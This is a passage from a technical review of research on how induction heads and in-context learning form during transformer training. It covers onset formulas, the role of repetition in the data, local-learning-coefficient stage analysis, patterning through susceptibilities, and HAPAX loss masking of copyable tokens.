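| 32 | 1,024 | 2,170 | 71 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

The last row is the setting used for Pythia. With a larger batch or a longer context, induction heads start to form after fewer updates but more tokens. This helps explain why reported onsets range from 64 million tokens to several billion.

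Model size had no detectable effect, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' observation that small and large models go through the phase change at a similar point.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this figure overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts include the batch size and the context size as factors, so they would rise together even if the formula predicted the number of updates, $U$, poorly. In a fairer test, the formula was fitted to 80% of the models and used to predict $U$ for the other 20%. It explained 77–93% of the variation, which is still a good result for two variables. The evidence on large models is more limited because all six Pythia models used the same batch and context size.

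### Repetition that can be relied on

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads appear, while repetition in the text affects whether they appear and how strong they become. Aoyama and colleagues divided natural text into passages of 64 tokens and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but did not significantly change when the heads began to form. When 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

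They then distinguished two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, and reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In the invented passage "tea cup red hat tea cup red box tea pot", four of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "tea" is again followed by "cup" and the second "cup" by "red", but the second "red" and the third "tea" are followed by new words, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

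The team trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, based on how often pairs of tokens occur in web text. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values reversed, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Copying is a poor strategy if repeated words usually have new successors, however many there are. The fitted boundary is

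$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If one token in ten is a repeat, the reliability must be about 0.37 for the strongest head to reach a predicted score of 0.5. If only one in 100 is a repeat, the reliability must be about 0.89.

In fully artificial data, repetition was not enough to form induction heads when each word was otherwise independent of the one before it. Even when repetition had a frequency and reliability of 0.9, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, though other measures showed partial induction behaviour. Grouping words into categories, or making a few words much more common than the rest, mattered only near the boundary between conditions where induction heads form and conditions where they don't. These experiments change the training text, but loss masking can weaken the incentive to copy while keeping natural text.

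### Why longer contexts help in one study and hurt in another

The square law seems to conflict with the results on text. In the theory, doubling the context quadruples the training time, whereas the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts about 35% fewer updates. They suggest that with a longer context, the model sees more tokens in each update, encounters more repeated pairs, and has to find the right match among more alternatives.

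The theory includes only one effect of longer contexts, which is that retrieval becomes harder. It assumes that every update averages over all possible sequences, so a longer context cannot improve the gradient. It also assumes that each sequence contains one repeated item, whatever its length. In ordinary pretraining, the two helpful effects it omits, better gradients and more repeated items, seem to dominate over most of the range that Aoyama and colleagues tested. At the longest contexts, they saw signs that induction heads form later, which would be expected if the helpful effects level off, but they were not sure that this reversal is systematic or that harder retrieval causes it.

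An earlier onset is also not always better. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size to 64 made the onset earlier and lowered the final loss. Increasing it further raised the loss, probably because the model then gets too few updates from a fixed amount of text.

The experiments on natural text confirm that repetition promotes induction heads, and they show that the square law cannot be applied directly to pretraining. They do not test the three subcircuits or the restriction to 19 dimensions. Edelman and colleagues left open whether simple strategies delay induction in language models. But other researchers have found that language models also learn in stages, using the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a model's weights.

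### In-context learning that fades

A model that forms an induction circuit may later stop using it. A 2023 paper led by Singh reported that ICL can emerge in a transformer and then disappear if training continues long enough. The 2024 image task could not reproduce this because its labels changed with every sequence, so a model always needed the prompt. Singh and colleagues note that ICL may fade when several solutions compete, for instance when a model can also store the right labels in its weights.

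In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that the strategy that replaces in-context learning (ICL) reuses parts of the ICL circuit. The two strategies can therefore cooperate as well as compete, because training that strengthens a shared part for one also helps the other. This makes it harder to track training with head scores, because a component may remain important after its role has changed.

The fading of ICL in small models differs from the drop in induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt found in some Pythia heads, and from the falling token-loss difference that Kapl and colleagues reported. Few-shot performance kept improving in the latter two cases, so neither result shows that language models lose the ability to learn from examples. They may keep it because new text keeps introducing names and facts they have not stored, so the prompt remains useful.

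## Singular learning theory and the stages of training

In Edelman and colleagues' Markov chain experiments, models counted single symbols before they formed induction heads. Researchers at Timaeus and the University of Melbourne found a similar sequence in a small language model. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure from singular learning theory.

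Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much the weights can vary without raising the loss. It is defined without reference to induction heads or any other component, so it might reveal changes that nobody was looking for.

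### How fast the low-loss weights run out

Near a minimum of the loss, some changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, while others barely affect it. The more freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss, the more degenerate the minimum. To make this precise, take all the weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the volume they fill shrinks roughly as a power of $\varepsilon$:

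$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ is a constant. The full formula also contains a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which matters less.

With a single weight, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is $w^2$, it is at most $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4.

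| $\varepsilon$ | Length of the interval for $w^2$ | Length of the interval for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

When $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, the interval for $w^2$ becomes 10 times shorter, but the one for $w^4$ becomes only about three times shorter. A lower LLC therefore means that the volume of low-loss weights shrinks more slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls, so the minimum is more degenerate.

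The LLC does not measure how steep the loss is. If the loss is $100w^2$ instead of $w^2$, the interval is 10 times shorter at every $\varepsilon$, but it shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. When each weight has its own term in the loss, the contributions add up, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If all $d$ weights of a model behaved like $w^2$, its LLC would be $d/2$.

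One can therefore think of the LLC as half of an effective number of parameters. Halving $\varepsilon$ shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^\lambda$, so specifying weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum takes $\lambda$ more bits. For this reason, researchers also treat the LLC as a measure of a model's complexity.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

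$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right]$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the model's current weights, $n$ is the number of data samples, and $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss on those samples with weights $w$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random weights near $w^*$, which have the probability density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

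The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the density favours weights with low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours weights close to $w^*$.

The one-weight examples show why this works. If $\gamma$ is small enough to ignore, the average loss under this density is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same values as before.

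In a real network, researchers approximate the average with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of training. The sampler starts at $w^*$ and takes many small steps, each of which follows the gradient towards a lower loss, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. When the loss landscape around $w^*$ is more degenerate, the noise raises the loss less, so the estimate is lower.

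### Loss against complexity

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian inference, the data gradually shift probability from one region of possible weights to another. For a region around a minimum $w^*$, the leading terms of a quantity called the free energy are

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Regions with a lower free energy have a higher probability. The first term penalises high loss and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. With little data, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. In the following invented example, the simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and the complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20:

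| Samples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 628 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,084 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,230 |

At about 9,100 samples, the preference switches abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one. The loss then falls and the LLC rises.

Training by gradient descent is only analogous to Bayesian inference. As evidence for the analogy, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that small autoencoders switched rapidly between solutions under both procedures, and that the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) changed suddenly when they switched.

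### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a two-layer, attention-only model through about 50,000 training steps. The model had 3 million parameters, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it trained on text from the Pile. At each checkpoint, the team ran the sampler 20 times for 200 steps each. The estimates for the whole run took about 200 hours on one GPU.

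The team divided training into stages by smoothing the LLC curve and placing boundaries where it was flat when plotted against the logarithm of training time. These points could be peaks, troughs or brief pauses in a rise or fall. The team drew the boundaries before looking for what the model had learned between them.

| Stage | Training steps | LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts the next token from the current one (bigrams) |
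| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Mostly levels off | No significant change found |

Around the end of LM1, the model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies in the training data. Their cross-entropy (the average loss measured against those frequencies) was 0.3 nats above the minimum. During LM2, the model began to use each token's position, which it needs for longer sequences. It became better at completing words that its small vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "L/in/ux".

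During LM2, the weights of the heads that would become previous-token heads and induction heads also began to compose, although the model's outputs and attention patterns showed no sign of induction yet. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token through LM3 and LM4. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose, and so did the token-loss difference.

Olsson and colleagues described the phase change as a single episode. In this model, it looks more like the last part of a longer sequence, in which previous-token heads begin to form before induction heads. Muşat and colleagues found the opposite order in their simplified model, where first-layer attention emerged last. The training data may explain the disagreement. Before induction heads form, attending to the previous token already helps predict common three-token sequences in ordinary text, but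 it has no such use in a list of random items and labels.

Each step covered 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so LM4 lasted from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, close to the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models. However, Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to models with at least 50 million parameters, predicts that induction heads start to form after about 1,400 updates at this batch and context size. This model took roughly six times as long, so the formula evidently does not apply to it.

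### What the LLC adds

The LLC's main advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing what to look for. A prefix-matching score can show when an induction head forms, but it does not help find a bigram stage. In this model, the loss curve did not clearly show the stage boundaries either.

The LLC cannot identify what has changed, though, so Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the stages using the same kinds of scores as other researchers, including prefix matching. They tried a range of scores after drawing the boundaries. Many things change early in training, so some of these scores were likely to change during any stage. The match between stages and structures would be stronger evidence if the team had predicted it.

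The team trained the model with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared each time, which makes a fluke less likely. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into two further stages. Estimates were noisy late in training, so the team drew no conclusions from the split.

The fall in the LLC during LM3 is harder to explain. In the Bayesian account, transitions typically make a model more complex, and a fall is possible only because lowering the LLC at constant loss also reduces the free energy. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may cause the fall, but they acknowledge that no theory yet accounts for such stages. They had a more concrete explanation for a second transformer, trained on linear regression. Its LLC fell as many of its normalisation weights shrank to zero, after which the output no longer depended on many other parameters.

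Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence of a link and leave causation to later work. The published title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, omits the word "Drives" from the earlier title. The new title fits the evidence better, since the team observed degeneracy and structure changing together but did not manipulate either.

### One head at a time

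An LLC for the whole model cannot show which component changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted the estimate in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. In the weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only one head's weights. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code. Researchers can also combine the two.

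The team applied these measures to the 16 heads of the same model, from the same training run. To classify the heads independently, they mean-ablated each one and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attended to the current token, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which help to predict memorised sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent, such as "neither … nor".

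The weight-refined LLC curves of all 16 heads started out alike and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the head types. At the end of training, second-layer heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher values, while the induction heads and a head that matched brackets had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as complexity, because "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is a much shorter description than a long list of phrases.

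Ablating each head at successive checkpoints is simpler and takes less computation than estimating the refined LLC, and it also distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and one of the induction heads. The refined LLC more clearly distinguished the other induction head, 1:6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero), but ablation was better at showing that one first-layer head had an unusual role early in training.

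### Two induction heads at different times

At the end of training, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. The team therefore predicted that 1:6 specialises in repeated patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the model's predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters for 1:6 than for 1:7. This test is useful because the team made its prediction first, but they judged the difference by looking at selected examples.

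The curves on code also suggested that the two heads form at different times. The curve for 1:7 reached its turning point and its peak several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time and measured the token-loss difference over training, so that any improvement from induction had to come from the other head. With 1:6 ablated, the token-loss difference rose around when the curve for 1:7 peaked. With 1:7 ablated, it rose later, around the peak for 1:6.

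The ablations, which do not depend on the LLC, are good evidence that the heads formed one after the other in this run. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image task, where one induction head emerged before the rest. A phase change that looks like one event in the token-loss difference can therefore consist of several heads forming in turn. Researchers could also have used prefix-matching scores to tell when each head formed, so the refined LLC was not essential to this finding.

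The method was more useful for finding a circuit that nobody had described. Wang and colleagues calculated refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simple patterns such a model can learn. During LM3, the values began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rise for second-layer heads. This suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from handling simple sequences to supporting the second layer.

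The team tested the idea on sentences with brackets. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads and let the change reach only the second-layer head that matches brackets. When the brackets were nested, the ablation raised the loss, starting at the point in training when the team expected the heads to change roles. With unnested brackets, the ablation had little effect by the end of training.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

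A stronger test of the theory is to use it to control what a model learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to speed up or suppress induction by changing how much each token counts in training. They chose the tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

They can estimate a susceptibility without retraining the model. As with the refined LLC, a sampler varies the weights of one head. For each variation, the researchers record the average loss $L(w)$ and the loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ on token $y$ after context $x$. The susceptibility is

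$$\chi_{xy} = -\,\text{Cov}\left[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

The covariance shows whether the variations that damage the model's predictions in general do unusually large or small damage to this one.

With 16 heads, every token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. Together they form a matrix $\chi$ that connects small changes in the data, $dh$, with the resulting changes in the heads, $d\mu$. If the researchers want a particular change in the heads, they can invert the relationship:

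$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the target. Earlier work showed that the second principal component of the matrix links the induction circuit with tokens that complete a repeated sequence. According to the theory, changing the weight of tokens based on their value on this component should therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit.

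Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on tokens with values below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They left tokens with values above 0 unchanged and used intermediate weights for those in between. They then trained four new models in each condition, with the architecture that Hoogland and colleagues had used:

| Weight of the strongest induction tokens | Weight of a token with a value of −1 | Induction heads |
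|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | 1.5 | Earlier and stronger |
| 4 | 2.5 | Earlier and stronger, often three |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Wang and Murfet describe the suppression as delaying or preventing the circuit, but the experiment doesn't show which. They trained the models for about 20,000 steps. The circuit usually forms well before then, but it might still have formed much later with more training.

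### How much the theory contributed

Predictably, a model forms fewer induction heads when training ignores repeated sequences. Aoyama and colleagues had already prevented them from forming by reducing repetition in natural text. Wang and Murfet's new step was to pick the tokens to ignore based on a trained model's responses, with no explicit rule about repetition.

They did not compare this method with a simpler one, such as searching the text for repeated pairs of tokens and changing their weights directly. For induction, the simpler method might work just as well. Wang and Murfet argue that a single pattern can appear in many different examples, so simple filtering may miss some of them or disturb other patterns. This argument is more persuasive for patterns that are hard to define than for exact repetition.

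Their own intervention was not perfectly selective either, because suppressing induction also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. On the original text, the unchanged model had the lowest loss, models with extra weight on induction tokens did worse, and the model with suppressed induction had the highest loss. Earlier and stronger induction heads therefore did not improve prediction overall, though this comparison covers one model from each condition.

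A second experiment tested the theory on a task where the right intervention was less obvious. Transformers had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. In the training data, counting opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking the nesting, so a model could learn either method. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that should favour one method, added more of them to the training data, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

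On held-out sequences that only the nesting method classifies correctly, models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy. One altered dataset reduced this to 0.4%, as intended, and the other raised it to 50%. The theory predicted that the second dataset would raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of the nesting solution more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a theory that describes infinitesimal ones. The method therefore found useful data, but its success in changing the models' behaviour did not confirm the theory's explanation of that change.

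### Sensitivity to the sampler

All these estimates depend on the settings of the sampler. Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways in which it can fail:

- With steps that are too large, the estimate can grow without limit.
- With steps that are too small, the estimate does not settle before sampling ends.
- With too weak a pull towards $w^*$, the sampler escapes to better weights elsewhere, so it no longer measures the surroundings of $w^*$.

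Settings that work at the end of training can fail at an earlier checkpoint, so the team tested them at several checkpoints. They also used the same sequence of random noise at each checkpoint, which smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape.

Temperature is another choice. The original estimator sets $\beta$ to $1/\log n$, but Hoogland and colleagues used a higher temperature, based on the batch size instead of the dataset size. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often change the original setting because the sampler then behaves better, and that the theory allows other multiples of $1/\log n$.

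Such choices can affect the conclusions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-model analysis on other kinds of text, the fall in LM3 flattened out for many of them. For others, it ran from 5,500 to 8,000 steps instead of 6,500 to 8,500. The team thought a small change in the sampler, which raised $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, was a more likely cause than the text. If so, the boundaries around LM3 are uncertain by about a thousand steps, and the fall may not always appear. The boundaries also depend on how the curve is smoothed and what threshold counts as flat.

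Using the estimator during training raises a deeper problem, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards $w^*$ was strong enough, but they have no theoretical explanation for this. Researchers have checked the estimator in deep linear networks, which are simple enough for theory to give the true LLC, but nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. Wang and colleagues therefore do not guarantee their absolute values and rely instead on how the values rank, for example on which of two heads has the higher LLC.

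The researchers also compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, an established measure of curvature that needs less tuning. In the language model, the trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. This partial agreement supports the LLC because the two measures use different information and are unlikely to have the same errors.

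### From 16 heads to thousands

The language-model experiments all use the same two-layer architecture with no MLPs and 3 million parameters. Wang and colleagues analysed the same training run as Hoogland and colleagues, and the three papers share authors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups working with different models.

Hoogland and colleagues call their results case studies and do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way. They expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in a whole model's LLC. In a model with a thousand heads, many changes may overlap, and the LLC curve might have no flat points between them. Refined LLCs could help, but researchers would first have to decide which components and kinds of text to examine.

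The amount of computation required is another obstacle for patterning. Training the small model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, while computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many. The method also started from a trained model that already contained the circuit. Wang and Murfet reply that the computation needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to model size, whereas the computation needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size. They also propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only during short, critical parts of training.

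They add that a team including Urdshals, Lau and Murfet estimated LLCs in billion-parameter models in 2025, and that preliminary work has measured susceptibilities in similar models. This suggests that the measurements are feasible at that scale, but not that large models go through the same stages or respond to the same interventions. Since few-shot ability grows with model size, experiments on a 3-million-parameter model also provide little evidence about which heads produce it.

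## Training models with less incentive to copy

Ablating heads in a trained model can show which ones it relies on, but not which ones it needed earlier in training. If function-vector (FV) heads develop from induction heads, as the precursor conjecture holds, removing induction heads after training might hurt performance little even though the model could not have learned its few-shot tasks without them. Conversely, a model may depend on its induction heads only because they formed first, and might have learned the same tasks another way without them.

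To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the training and see what the model still learns. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) by removing the reward for copying. They wanted to know what else a model learns when its induction circuit is weak, and they used a much larger model than Wang and Murfet, whose patterning aimed to control the circuit itself.

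### Heads that grow back

The team first tried to suppress the heads directly by adding a penalty in the loss for the attention pattern that the prefix-matching score measures. When they computed the penalty on separate sequences of random tokens, the model avoided the pattern there but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text, the scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences. Its heads attended one position away from the usual one and read the information there.

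In a model with 160 million parameters, the team reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model developed about three times as many high-scoring heads as a model trained without resets. When the team also reset the optimizer's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled.

These failures suggest that a model will find some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss. They also show that a model with a low prefix-matching score can still copy. The team therefore stopped intervening on the heads and changed the loss instead.

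### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

The new method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of ignored positions is

$$M = \left\{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\right\}$$

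The training loss is the average over all other positions. The model still reads the ignored tokens and can use them to predict later ones.

To apply the rule by hand, take the invented sentence "the old ferry left and the old ferry sank", with each word as one token. The first five words contain no repeated pair, so they all count. The rest work out as follows:

| Position | Token | Pair it completes | Pair seen earlier? | Counts towards the loss? |
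|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the | "and the" | No | Yes |
| 7 | old | "the old" | Yes | No |
| 8 | ferry | "old ferry" | Yes | No |
| 9 | sank | "ferry sank" | No | Yes |

The second "the" counts even though the word has occurred before, because an induction head could not have predicted it from "and". At the last position, an induction head would wrongly predict "left".

This last case is typical of the tokens that still count toward the loss. The rule excludes any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, so copying the earlier successor is wrong at every position that counts. HAPAX removes the reward for copying but keeps the penalty for copying wrongly, which creates an incentive to avoid repetition. This incentive affects how the few-shot results should be interpreted.

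### Less copying, but not none

Şahin and colleagues trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads, using the Pythia models' settings. They trained both on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, about twice the compute-optimal amount for that size. The HAPAX rule masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%.

A model that learns from fewer tokens might copy less for that reason alone. As a control, the team trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each context, chosen at random. They tested copying with sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, where the model had to supply the last one. After 5,000 training steps, the results were:

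| Training | Accuracy on random repetition (%) | Loss on held-out text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5 | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3 | 3.76 |

Masking random tokens made almost no difference, so the effect depends on which tokens HAPAX masks. The HAPAX model's higher loss also shows how much copying contributes to predicting ordinary text, although part of the increase may come from the model's tendency to avoid repetition.

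The HAPAX model could still copy to some extent at the end of training. After 19,900 steps, its accuracy on random repetition was 66% below the standard model's. If the standard model was still near 94%, the HAPAX model was at around 30%, which would mean that some copying came back after step 5,000. The experiment can therefore show what a model learns when copying is weak, but not when it is absent.

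The suppression looks more complete on natural text. When the team repeated passages from Wikipedia, the HAPAX model's peak accuracy was no higher than on the same passages without the repeat, and its accuracy then fell. The model also did much worse on extractive tasks. For example, its accuracy at picking the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%.

### Few-shot accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks

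The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, 26 from Todd and colleagues' collection and eight that involved translating a single word into English. Each prompt contained five examples. The team ran every task with ordinary prompts, drawing the examples at random, and again with target-excluded prompts, leaving out any example that had the same answer as the query.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard, ordinary prompts | HAPAX, ordinary prompts | Standard, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
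|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letter rules (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model was about a point behind on average, but it did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. With the target excluded, it was seven points ahead on average and did better on 26 of 28 such tasks.

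### What excluding the target removes

The exclusion is meant to remove correct answers that a model gets by reusing an answer from the prompt. One of the tasks is to name the instrument that a musician plays, and it has only four possible answers. If they were equally common, the chance that at least one of five random examples had the right answer would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%$$

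A model that repeated any answer from the prompt would be right about a quarter of the time without knowing anything about the musician. The standard model scored 23.9% on this task with ordinary prompts and 0% when the target was excluded from the prompt. It had apparently learned which answers were possible, but not what each musician played.

However, the exclusion favors the HAPAX model. The right answer never appears in the examples, so repeating an answer from them always fails and avoiding those answers helps. HAPAX trains the model to avoid them, because the token that followed the earlier occurrence is wrong at every position counted in the loss.

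The distortion is worst in tasks with few labels. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples carry the wrong label when the target is excluded, and a model can answer correctly by picking the missing label. On sentiment, the HAPAX model rose from 17.4% with ordinary prompts to 36.8% with the target excluded, while the standard model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached 86.7% with the target excluded but only 28.8% with ordinary prompts. A model that judged the sentiment of the text should not do so much better when every example has the wrong label.

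The seven-point lead is therefore poor evidence that HAPAX improves few-shot learning. The better evidence comes from tasks in which almost every query has its own answer, so that excluding the target changes little:

| Task, ordinary prompts | Standard model (%) | HAPAX model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |

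Avoiding repetition may help here too, by stopping the model from giving another example's answer. But it cannot produce the right plural or capital, so the HAPAX model must have learned these tasks, and it did so with much weaker copying than the standard model.

On many other tasks, neither model did well enough for a useful comparison. The standard model scored 0.7% on antonyms and the HAPAX model 2.2%, and both models scored below 10% on six of the eight translation tasks. The team also did not subtract accuracy without examples, so some of the correct answers may reflect general knowledge. However, both models improved on most tasks when given five examples instead of one, so the examples did help.

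### Classification still needs the labels

With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model scored far below the standard model on the three sentence-level tasks. Its accuracy was 5.6% on sorting news stories by topic (versus 32.7% for the standard model), 5.2% on common-sense questions (versus 20.4%) and 17.4% on sentiment (versus 64.6%).

The team counts these as abstractive tasks and treats the standard model's advantage as partly an artefact of copying labels. But users also want a classifier to use the labels in the prompt, as when someone shows a model five labelled reviews and expects a sixth label from the same set. In the attention-blocking experiment by Cho and colleagues, classification also depended heavily on the labels in the prompt. Abstractive tasks where each query has a new answer thus seem to need little copying, but a model that avoids repetition does poorly on those that reuse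 a few labels.

The weakness shrank with scale. In the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the HAPAX model scored 23.2% on the sentence-level tasks with ordinary prompts, against 41.2% for the standard model. Over all 34 tasks, it scored slightly higher than the standard model, 25.2% to 23.0%.

### The same start without the phase change

With the target excluded, accuracy on abstractive few-shot tasks began to rise at about the same time in both models. If induction heads had to form first, suppressing them should have delayed this rise.

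The timing is clearest in the team's two extra pairs of runs, which used different random seeds. In the standard models, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, at the end of the phase change. Target-excluded accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in the standard and HAPAX models together. Yin and Steinhardt had found that few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared. Their prompts could contain the right answer, so that early gain may have come from copying it.

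The extra runs used different seeds, hardware and numerical precision from the main runs, and they stopped at 18,000 steps. They still agreed with the main runs on the timing and the head scores, so those results are unlikely to be an accident of one run. The detailed task results come from a single seed at each model size, so the smaller differences between tasks are uncertain.

The random-masking control is less helpful on this point because it stopped at step 5,000, after copying had appeared but when abstractive learning was only beginning. It therefore cannot show how learning from a third fewer tokens would alone affect final accuracy on these tasks.

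### A stricter version

Exact matching leaves some incentive to copy, since a word can recur in a different form. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are two tokens, but the standard model represents them with very similar vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). The team trained a third variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, which treats tokens as matching when their similarity exceeds 0.3. This rule masked 52.5% of the training text.

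The stricter model's accuracy on random repetition was 89% lower than the standard model's. Its average few-shot accuracy over the 34 tasks was also lower, at 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the target excluded. It still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, about as many as the standard model, and it did better at translation (7.9% compared with 4.3%).

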